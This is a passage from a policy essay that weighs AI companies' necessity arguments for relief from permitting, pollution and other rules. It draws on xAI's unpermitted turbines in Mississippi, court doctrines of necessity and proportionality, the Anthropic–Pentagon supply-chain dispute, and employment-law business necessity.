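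Leaving would have achieved less than the threat implied. The EU AI Act as a whole, like its copyright recital, applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever their engineers work, and SB 1047 would have covered developers outside California in much the same way. Moving staff to Texas or London wouldn't have freed OpenAI from either law. It would have had to give up its customers in those markets, and losing tens of millions of European users would have cost it far more than writing a safety policy.

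## Do data centres need relief from permitting and pollution rules?

A company can avoid an air permit more easily than a safety law, because it can build in the next county or state, and officials who want the investment know this. That helps explain why the argument for relief has had more practical success with energy than with copyright or safety testing.

In October 2025, seven months after the letter on fair use, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House about electricity. He argued that the United States could not keep its advantage in AI unless it closed an "electron gap" with China and freed new power plants from a "regulatory chokehold". In 2024, China added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity and the United States added 51 GW. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. He asked for a national target of adding 100 GW a year. The White House had made a similar argument that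 July in its AI Action Plan, which proposed exempting data centres from some environmental reviews and opening federal land to them. Trump signed an order on data-centre permits the day the plan was released, according to the Georgetown University think tank CSET.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because wind and solar made up more than four-fifths of the capacity China added, and they produce far less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants. The Action Plan leaves wind and solar out of its proposals for new energy, as CSET points out. That same month, the Interior Department began sending routine wind and solar approvals to the secretary's office for review. So the administration was citing China's building as a reason for relief while slowing wind and solar projects, which accounted for most of what China built.

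American data centres need a lot more power. They used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects them to use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, which would require 74 to 132 GW of supply. RAND researchers estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if chip production kept growing at its recent pace. Lehane's target would add more in two years than the laboratory's high estimate for all American data centres, although he also means it to replace old plants and serve other customers. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Lehane still has to show that permitting and pollution rules cause the shortage.

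### What Washington has granted

| Relief | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order on data-centre permits, July 2025 | Quicker federal reviews for projects that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) or cost at least $500 million, and building on federal land | In force; the Energy Department has chosen four of its own sites |
| Emergency orders under the Federal Power Act | Power plants stay open past their closing dates | 90 days at a time; the department has repeatedly renewed the first, from May 2025, and added plants in several states |
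| Mercury exemptions, April 2025 | Dozens of coal plants get two more years to meet stricter limits on toxic metals | Run to July 2029 |
| Construction before an air permit | Developers may start parts of a site that emit nothing | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the change in September 2025 and planned a rule for 2026 |
| New turbine standards, January 2026 | Looser nitrogen oxide limits for temporary gas turbines | Final, but the EPA refused to excuse trailer-mounted turbines from permits |
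| Grid connection for large users | Standard federal terms in place of state-by-state ones | The Energy Department asked the federal regulator for them in October 2025 |

Some of these measures let a company build sooner, and others let it pollute more. If a developer pours foundations six months early and then gets the same air permit, the plant's emission limits don't change, though the neighbours lose some bargaining power because a half-built plant is harder to refuse. The mercury exemptions and the looser turbine limits allow pollution that the old rules would have stopped. A legislator could grant all of the first kind of relief and none of the second, and Lehane's letter is mostly about the first kind.

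The first emergency order was issued eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, and it kept the plant open. The best argument for this policy is that an existing plant can supply 1.4 GW immediately, which no new plant can do. But the department justified the order by the risk of a summer shortage, then renewed it in November and February. The owner put the net cost at $80 million for roughly the first four months, and electricity customers across much of the Midwest are paying it, whether or not they live near a data centre.

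### What a project waits for

| Step | Typical time | Would permit relief shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for a large gas plant | The law gives regulators a year from a complete application | Yes |
| Full federal environmental review | About two years, but only where a project needs federal land, money or approval | Yes |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | Nearly five years for the median plant finished in 2023, according to the Berkeley laboratory | Partly |
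| Large gas turbine, ordered in 2025 | Several years, up to seven | No |
| Large transformer | About two and a half years, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie | No |
| Building the data centre | One to three years | Only by allowing an earlier start |

These times don't add up to a total, because a sensible developer starts as many steps as possible at once. The site opens when the slowest is finished:

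*T* = max(permits, grid, equipment, construction)

Permit relief speeds up a project only if the permit is what is holding it up. Suppose permits take 12 months, construction 24 and turbine delivery 40, all starting at the same time. Abolishing the permits would save no time, because the developer would still wait 40 months for turbines. Halving the turbine wait would save 16 months, and construction would then be the slowest step.

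Lehane's own letter supports this. He reports that lead times for critical equipment "now often exceed two years", and his first set of requests is for tax credits, grants and a strategic reserve of copper and other materials, none of which would exempt anyone from a pollution rule. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues instead that America could build the gas plants and pipelines, and that the main obstacles are "institutional and regulatory". That argument is most convincing for power lines. Lehane's example, the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, took 13 years, far longer than it takes to buy cable.

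Grid connection is partly a regulatory problem too, but the obstacle is the connection queue rather than pollution limits. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* describes waits of years from Northern Virginia to Texas, which push developers to build their own power plants. A cleaner way to connect sooner is to agree to use less power at peak times. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing grid could take on 76 GW of new large users if they cut their use by 0.25% over a year, equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours. The study left out local bottlenecks in the wires, so the practical figure is lower. Lehane also asks for this arrangement, and says OpenAI designs its data centres to reduce their demand at peak times. It's probably the most useful request in the letter, and it needs no exemption from clean-air law.

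### Turbines on trailers

Permitting was the slow step for Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. In 2024 it opened Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. The local utility couldn't supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In January 2025 it applied for a permit covering 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 from the air. The county health department granted the permit in July.

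xAI then did the same thing on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. That July the state regulator told the company that the turbines would need no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Between August and December xAI installed 27 of them, able to generate 495 MW. In January 2026 the EPA made clear that such turbines do need permits. On 10 March Mississippi issued one for a permanent plant of 41 turbines, a week after an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House, as Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, reported.

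The trailers stayed, and the company brought in more. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April. The site had 46 turbines by early May, according to state figures reported by Gizmodo, and 69 by the summer. Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* describes an agreement with the state under which the company will remove the last turbines by July 2027, when the permitted plant is due to have replaced them. By then, the site will have depended on "temporary" turbines for almost two years.

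In June the Justice Department asked the court to end the lawsuit, arguing that the data centre was vital to military operations. King (2026) reports in *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* that the department had never before argued in court that it could end a citizens' suit over pollution. In October xAI told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok", the company's chatbot, "for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

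Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's attempt on 19 October. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) describes the new complaint the department filed four days later, which makes a similar argument. On 30 October Brown refused xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines don't count as "mobile sources", a category that would have excused them from permits. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but a court didn't have to share that view. The case continues, and the court has not yet ruled on penalties. xAI's best defence against them is that it relied on the regulator, since a company that asks the state and gets a written answer has behaved better than one that never asked.

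### The price of waiting

To obey the rule as the judge reads it, xAI would have had to wait around seven months, from the arrival of the first turbines in August 2025 until the state issued a permit the following March. The wait would have been shorter if xAI had applied earlier. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the chips for a one-gigawatt site at about $20 billion, so chips for 495 MW would cost about $10 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle wastes around $5.5 million a day, or nearly $1.2 billion over seven months.

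Cleaner turbines would have cost much less than that. Assuming that catalytic equipment to remove most of the nitrogen oxides costs $100 per kilowatt, fitting it to 495 MW of turbines would cost about $50 million, or a third of one per cent of the roughly $15 billion that a data centre of this size costs with its chips. A state that wanted to help could have sped up the permit and required the equipment, and xAI would have kept most of the benefit.

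The fines explain xAI's choice better than any argument about China. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counts one violation a day, xAI would owe up to about $45 million a year. If it counts each of the 27 turbines separately, xAI would owe up to $3.4 million a day, which is still less than the cost of idle chips, so a company in that position will run the turbines and argue about the permit later.

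It is harder to work out how much waiting would have harmed the country. The leading American models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a seven-month delay at xAI would not have shortened the American lead by seven months. But Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, and if xAI could rent out that older site because Colossus 2 was running, the turbines indirectly helped one of the leaders. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 also weakens the military argument, because xAI could run Grok for the armed forces there instead of renting the site out, unless it can show that the site is unsuitable. Even then, the Justice Department would need to say how much of Colossus 2 the military uses, since a chatbot for targeting may need a small part of it.

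### Electricity and chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI, and its small size counts against the claim that China will win because it has more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws 170 MW. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Google had a site of about Horinger's size in August 2024, two years before Huawei did.

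A lack of electricity isn't holding Horinger back. If it has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s. Matching that with Huawei's chips, at Horinger's efficiency, would take 2.4 GW plus cooling, which is well under 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. China could power such a site but doesn't have enough chips to fill it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, as Huawei. Construction isn't quicker at Horinger either, where each building took about two years.

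One site is a limited sample, and China may have larger ones that outsiders haven't found. Cheap power also helps make up for poor chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that a country with abundant power can link together more of the less efficient chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites reports of a site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's efficiency, the site would have about two-fifths of Colossus 2's present computing capacity, and newer chips would raise that share. But the record capacity for a single site has been doubling every seven months.

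The energy argument is stronger if China can import advanced chips, because its spare electricity would then matter a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An official who supports chip sales therefore has more reason to worry about China's lead in electricity than one who opposes them, and anyone who asks for pollution relief because of China should also consider export policy. For now, more American power plants would allow more American computing, which may be worth having, but they aren't needed to stay ahead of Chinese data centres such as those in Horinger.

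### The neighbours

The Southaven plant stands half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports later allegations of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. These figures are legal maximums that assume every turbine runs all year, so actual emissions should be lower. In Memphis, tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

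Other residents have filed a class action over noise and vibration, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* describes as near-constant. Separately, the NAACP (2026) complained that Mississippi held the permit hearing on an election day, nearly three hours' drive from the people who would live near the plant.

As part of the companies' reply, several of the largest, including xAI, pledged at the White House in March 2026 to cover the cost of the power their data centres need. Lehane writes that OpenAI wants to be a "net contributor" to the places where it builds, adding supply and keeping electricity affordable, and he promises construction jobs and new factories. These promises address the complaint about bills, but they don't reduce the pollution that reaches people living downwind of a turbine.

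Voters weren't persuaded. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, most of them proposals to restrict building, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. People who put a measure on the ballot usually already have a quarrel with a developer, so the results are weaker evidence about towns that held no vote. Still, a federal order that shortens an environmental review doesn't override a town's zoning, and a developer who has lost a local vote may have to start again somewhere else. If other towns now expect unpermitted turbines because of what happened in Southaven, xAI's seven-month saving may have delayed the rest of the industry by more than seven months.

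## How do courts test claims of public and military necessity?

A judge in Mississippi may have to decide how much it matters that the armed forces rely on xAI's chatbot. Courts have long heard similar claims of necessity. To judge them, they have had to ask what would happen otherwise, whether a less harmful alternative exists, and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Breaking the law to prevent something worse

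In criminal law, someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm can plead necessity. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Definitions vary, but American courts generally look for five things:

1. The harm was imminent.
2. The accused had no lawful way to avoid it.
3. Breaking the law could reasonably be expected to avert it.
4. The harm averted was greater than the harm done.
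5. The accused had not created the danger.

The accused has to offer some evidence for every element of a necessity defence, or the judge can keep the defence from the jury. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), prisoners who had escaped from a Washington jail said they had fled fires and beatings. The Supreme Court held that they also needed evidence that they had tried to surrender once they were out of danger. Necessity excuses a breach only while the danger lasts, which is a good argument for a sunset clause in any exemption that rests on an emergency.

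Most claims about the AI race would fail this test early, because the harm they predict is usually years away and lawful alternatives such as licences and quicker permits exist. xAI would have particular trouble with the fifth point, since a company that installs its chips before arranging a lawful power supply has created much of its own emergency. But a legislature can properly act on dangers that are neither imminent nor certain, so a government should not have to meet all five points before it changes a rule.

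The leading English case shows why judges distrust the plea of necessity. In July 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic. Its captain, Tom Dudley, escaped in an open boat with the mate, Edwin Stephens, a sailor named Edmund Brooks and the 17-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker. They had two tins of turnips and no water. After nearly three weeks Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, killed Parker, who was already very ill. The three men lived on his body until a ship picked them up four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died first.

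The court convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder anyway, though the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison. Lord Coleridge, the chief justice, objected that the principle "leaves to him who is to profit by it to determine the necessity". The jury had also found no greater need to kill the boy than to kill any of the others. This second point also applies to policy. Even if somebody has to bear the burden of American leadership in AI, it doesn't follow that it should be novelists, or the people who live beside a power plant in Southaven.

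A court will also reject the necessity defence when lawmakers have already weighed the competing harms. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a California group that supplied marijuana to seriously ill people argued that its members needed the drug. Congress had classified marijuana as a drug with no accepted medical use and allowed it only for approved research. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the defence cannot succeed when the legislature "has made a 'determination of values'". Three justices agreed with the result but wanted to leave open whether a patient with no other way to avoid suffering could still use the defence. Under this rule, a company that thinks Congress weighed clean air and computing wrongly has to ask Congress to change the law.

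### Suitable, necessary, balanced

Necessity also comes up when a government restricts people's rights and says it had to. Courts in Germany, Canada, Israel, the European Union and many other places then apply the proportionality test. The government must have a legitimate aim, and its measure must pass three further steps:

1. *Suitable*: the measure helps to achieve the aim.
2. *Necessary*: no less harmful measure would achieve the aim equally well.
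3. *Balanced*: the benefit justifies the harm.

Israel's Supreme Court applied all three steps of the proportionality test to a military claim in *Beit Sourik* (2004). The army was building a barrier to stop attacks from the West Bank, and villagers north-west of Jerusalem objected that a stretch of about 40 kilometres would cut them off from their fields. A group of retired officers proposed a less damaging route. The army's route passed the second step because the court accepted the army commander's opinion that it was safer, which meant the officers' route was not equally good. It failed the third step because the extra security was small and the extra harm to the villagers was large. The court cancelled the orders for about 30 of the 40 kilometres.

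The same thing can happen with the invented figures for free copying in the first section. In that example, licensing made the country slightly less likely to lead in AI than free copying did, so on a strict reading the exemption was necessary. It still fails the last step, because the small gain was worth less than the harm. An advocate who proves that nothing else works quite as well must therefore also show that the gain outweighs the harm.

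Strict scrutiny is the American counterpart of this test. The government must show a compelling interest and a measure "narrowly tailored" to it, which usually means the least restrictive one that works. There is no separate balancing step, although judges often weigh the harm when deciding whether a measure is narrow enough. Strict scrutiny applies only to a few kinds of law, such as those that classify people by race or restrict what they may say. Ordinary economic rules, and exemptions from them, need only a rational basis. Courts will therefore seldom ask whether Congress needed to exempt AI companies from a rule, so legislators have to ask that before they vote.

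### Two wartime claims

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court said that racial restrictions deserve "the most rigid scrutiny", but it hardly scrutinised the one before it. In 1942 the Army had ordered everyone of Japanese descent to leave much of the West Coast, and it sent about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, to camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in Oakland, stayed, and a federal court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the military authorities had believed that some people of Japanese descent were disloyal, that the need for action was great and that time was short.

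Evidence against the last claim existed even then. Justice Frank Murphy pointed out in dissent that nearly four months had passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order. Britain had held individual hearings for about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months. Hawaii had been attacked, and about a third of its people were of Japanese descent, yet the authorities there detained fewer than 2,000 of them.

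The government also withheld evidence. General John DeWitt, who gave the orders, had reported that people on the coast were signalling to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated these reports and found no evidence for them. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had estimated that only a small minority posed a danger and recommended dealing with people individually. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote telling the court not to rely on DeWitt's account of the signalling, but they replaced it with vaguer wording after the War Department objected. The first draft of DeWitt's report had said that lack of time was not the reason for excluding everyone, and the War Department had him change it.

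The legal historian Peter Irons and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found these documents in the early 1980s, and a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts called the 1944 decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided". The claim had failed on the point that matters most in an indispensability argument, because the government's own experts knew of a less harmful alternative. The government hid this from the judges, who could not have discovered it by deferring to the government.

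Eight years later the same court rejected a wartime claim. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over steel mills whose workers were about to strike for higher pay. The defence secretary, Robert Lovett, swore that a stoppage would immediately endanger the national defence, since nearly every weapon contained steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided that June, the court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

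The majority didn't find that Lovett was wrong. Black, who again wrote the main opinion, treated the question as one of who decides. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure and decided against it. Justice Tom Clark added that Congress had provided other procedures for such emergencies and that Truman had not followed them. One was a court order postponing a strike for 80 days, though Truman could fairly answer that the union had already delayed the strike longer than that at his request.

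The workers walked out within hours and stayed out for 53 days. Steel stocks kept arms factories running through the early weeks, but by late July the Army had shut its largest shell plant for lack of steel, and Lovett said that no enemy could have crippled production so badly. American forces in Korea were short of artillery shells that year, but the Army had been rationing shells before the strike began, and a Senate inquiry in 1953 blamed the shortage mostly on slow and muddled ordering at the Pentagon. The front held despite the shortage. The dispute ended when the administration let the companies raise prices by $5.20 a ton, more than it had offered them before the seizure.

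Lovett was right that a strike would damage war production, but wrong if he meant that the damage would be immediate or decisive. The price rise also shows that the government could have kept the mills open without seizing them. Seizure was necessary only if it also wanted to hold steel prices down. Someone who favours deference can still fairly say that the court took a serious risk with soldiers' lives. The affidavit before the court was honest, whereas the report it had trusted in 1944 was not, but the judges did not check for themselves how good the government's prediction was in either case.

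### What "necessary" means in trade law

Trade tribunals have had to define "necessary" more exactly, because the treaty they apply lets countries break its rules when a measure is "necessary" for certain aims. In *Korea – Beef* (2000), the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered a Korean law that made shops sell either domestic or imported beef, not both. Korea said this stopped butchers from passing off cheap imports as the more expensive local meat. The Appellate Body held that "necessary" is much closer in meaning to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution to" an aim.

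Korea lost because it already dealt with the same kind of fraud in other foods by checking records, inspecting shops and fining cheats, and it couldn't explain why this would not work for beef. The comparison is useful outside trade because claimants often already meet the same need in another way. For example, a developer that says it cannot pay for text may have licensed some of it, as OpenAI had.

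In a later case about internet gambling, decided in 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body settled who has to prove what. The country defending its measure must first show that it is necessary. If the other side then names an alternative, the defending country must show why that alternative is not "reasonably available". It can do so by showing that the alternative is merely theoretical or prohibitively expensive, but a higher cost alone is not enough. This is a fair way to divide the burden of proof when one side knows far more than the other about its own business.

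A separate clause on national security lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". Russia relied on it in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), after stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that no tribunal could review its decision, and the United States, though not a party, agreed. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency, and that a country must act in good faith and take measures that could at least plausibly protect its security interests. Russia easily met these requirements because it had been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014.

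The panel also said that political or economic differences are not by themselves an emergency. Three years later, other panels ruled against American steel tariffs that Washington had justified on national security grounds, because they found no emergency. Washington rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which by then had no members. A government that pleads national security to win a commercial race would have difficulty persuading such a panel, but the steel case suggests that it could ignore an unfavorable ruling.

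### A committee built to hear the plea

Most legal systems leave these questions to judges who know little about the subject. In 1978 the US Congress gave some of them to a committee instead. The Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from putting a listed species at risk of extinction, and that June the Supreme Court had used it to stop the Tellico Dam, a nearly finished federal project in Tennessee, because the dam threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", made up of senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state.

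The Endangered Species Committee's criteria for granting an exemption are close to a complete test of an indispensability argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the Committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters to a region or the nation, and that the applicant has acted in good faith. If the Committee grants the exemption, it must also require measures to limit the damage.

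The Endangered Species Committee considered the Tellico Dam in January 1979. The dam's supporters had a strong practical argument, since the government had already spent most of the money. The Committee's staff compared only the remaining costs and benefits. They estimated that finishing and running the project would cost about $7.2 million a year, counting the farmland it would flood, and bring in benefits of about $6.5 million a year. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, said that finishing the project wouldn't pay even though it was 95% complete. The Committee unanimously refused the exemption. The same day, it let Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming go ahead on condition that the builders paid to maintain whooping crane habitat.

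Congress then overruled it. Tellico's supporters added a few lines to a spending bill, President Jimmy Carter signed it that September, and the reservoir began to fill in November. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the fish came off the endangered list in 2022. The harm was thus smaller than opponents had feared, but that did not improve the economics of the dam. A careful procedure can establish whether a project is worth its cost, but a legislature can still ignore the finding.

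The Committee granted one more exemption, for timber sales in Oregon in 1992, and did not use its power again until March 2026. It then relied on a previously unused clause, under which it "shall grant" an exemption if the defence secretary finds one necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, made that finding for all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico because of lawsuits over the rules that protect wildlife there. He argues that a court might cancel the federal wildlife approvals on which drilling depends, which would halt about two million barrels a day, or 15% of American crude production, and raise the world oil price by an estimated 19% to 24% in 2027 (Department of War, 2026).

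These figures are serious, but they measure how bad a halt would be, not how likely it was. No halt was under way. A court had cancelled an earlier approval in August 2024, but it delayed the ruling's effect until December and then until May 2025, and the government issued a replacement in time. Hegseth wrote that he did not need "to wait to see" whether the threat came true. Yet the Committee needed only 18 days to act on his finding, and the 2024 ruling gave the government four months' notice even before the extension. If another court had given similar notice, he could have asked for the exemption then. The best reason for acting early is that a court might order an immediate halt next time.

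Hegseth also argued that the lawsuits tied up officials and discouraged investment, whatever the courts decided. Lawyers at Harvard's environmental and energy law programme found in *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026) that he supported the point about planning and uncertainty with one trade-press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit. Earthjustice's *Gulf, Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*, written for the plaintiffs, reports that drillers had recently told a court that the existing protections were not disrupting their work. Some of the uncertainty also came from a lawsuit by Louisiana, which thought the protections too strict. A court partly agreed with the state in January 2026.

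None of this affected the outcome. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that its usual standards do not apply once the secretary has made a finding, and voted unanimously for the exemption. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law is unclear on that point. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, for as long as the activity lasts. The Committee said existing safeguards would continue, but the Harvard lawyers doubt that anyone could enforce them under the act. Government scientists had found that drilling without precautions could jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain.

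The finding has also been hard to test in court. In May, the Justice Department argued that a federal trial court in Washington had no power to hear one challenge because only appeals courts may review the Committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a Maryland court ended the older suit over the wildlife approvals in June because the exemption had left the court nothing to decide.

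### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A few weeks before that vote, Hegseth had made another finding of necessity, this time against an AI company. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Defense Department under contract terms that forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused.

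Each side said it needed terms the other refused. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports the Pentagon's argument that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency. Anthropic feared that without the two limits, the military could use Claude to watch Americans on a large scale or to run armed drones by itself. Neither had to show that it had no alternative, since the department could buy from another supplier and Anthropic could give up the contract.

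The dispute reached the courts because the department did more than cancel the contract. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of military systems and out of contractors' work on them. Anthropic brought two cases, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the department had relied on two similar laws. Both laws require the secretary to find that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

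In California, Judge Rita Lin found little fit between the danger and the remedy. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She concluded that the government's reasons appeared "pretextual" and its real motive was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism (Breaking Defense, 2026). Her opinion also faults the department for giving the company no chance to respond and for not considering less intrusive measures (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). On 26 March she suspended the ban and the label while the case went on, but her order left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). That summer a judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally.

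On 25 September, the Washington court reached the opposite result on the other law, upholding the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear has some basis, because a supplier can change what its model will do by updating it, a customer may not notice until the model fails, and Anthropic had said openly that it objected to some uses.

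The two courts reviewed different orders and asked for different evidence. Lin asked whether the measures matched the danger and whether milder ones would have worked. Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao were satisfied that the department had "ample support" for thinking there was a risk. A reasonable fear of sabotage can justify removing Claude from military systems, which Lin's order allowed anyway. It is a much weaker justification for an order to every federal agency, including those with no military role. The department also gave itself up to 180 days to remove the software, which is a long time to keep using something it considered a sabotage risk, though replacing software that many systems depend on does take months.

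On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the Pentagon could keep removing Claude in the meantime.

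## What must a company prove when it pleads business necessity?

In Anthropic's two cases, judges disagreed about how much evidence a government must produce when it pleads necessity. Companies also plead necessity in disputes about hiring, access to a rival's network, mergers, workplace safety and personal data. Lawmakers and judges have spent decades deciding what has to be proved in each kind of case, and AI companies' requests for exemptions raise many of the same problems.

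### Tests that keep people out of jobs

Until 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, let Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina work only in the labour department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the departments that ran the plant. On 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests and a high-school diploma from anyone it hired into the better-paid departments.

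The requirements applied to everyone but excluded far more Black workers. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two that Duke Power used. A vice president testified that the company expected the requirements to improve the general quality of its staff. The company had not studied whether they did, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well.

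The workers won in the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a practice that excludes Black workers and has no proven connection to the job is illegal even if the employer meant well. "The touchstone is business necessity," he wrote, and the employer has to prove it.

Eighteen years later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made the employer's task much easier. The case concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where nonwhite workers filled most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. Justice Byron White wrote for a majority of five that a hiring practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but didn't have to be "essential" or "indispensable". The employer had to offer evidence of its reasons, but the workers had to persuade the judge that those reasons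 weren't good enough. White argued that almost no employer could prove a practice indispensable. If the word is taken literally, he was right, because a business can nearly always manage some other way.

Congress overruled the decision two years later. It found that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections, and it set out to restore the earlier meaning of business necessity, as the text in the EEOC's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991) records. (The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, is the federal agency that enforces the law.) A case now has three steps:

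1. *Unequal effect*: the workers show that a practice excludes one group much more often than another.
2. *Employer's proof*: the employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. *Less discriminatory alternative*: the workers can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a less unequal effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

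An employer can't use business necessity to excuse intentional discrimination. Congress avoided the word "indispensable", and advocates of a strict test and of a lenient one both claimed victory.

### Good enough, or as good as possible?

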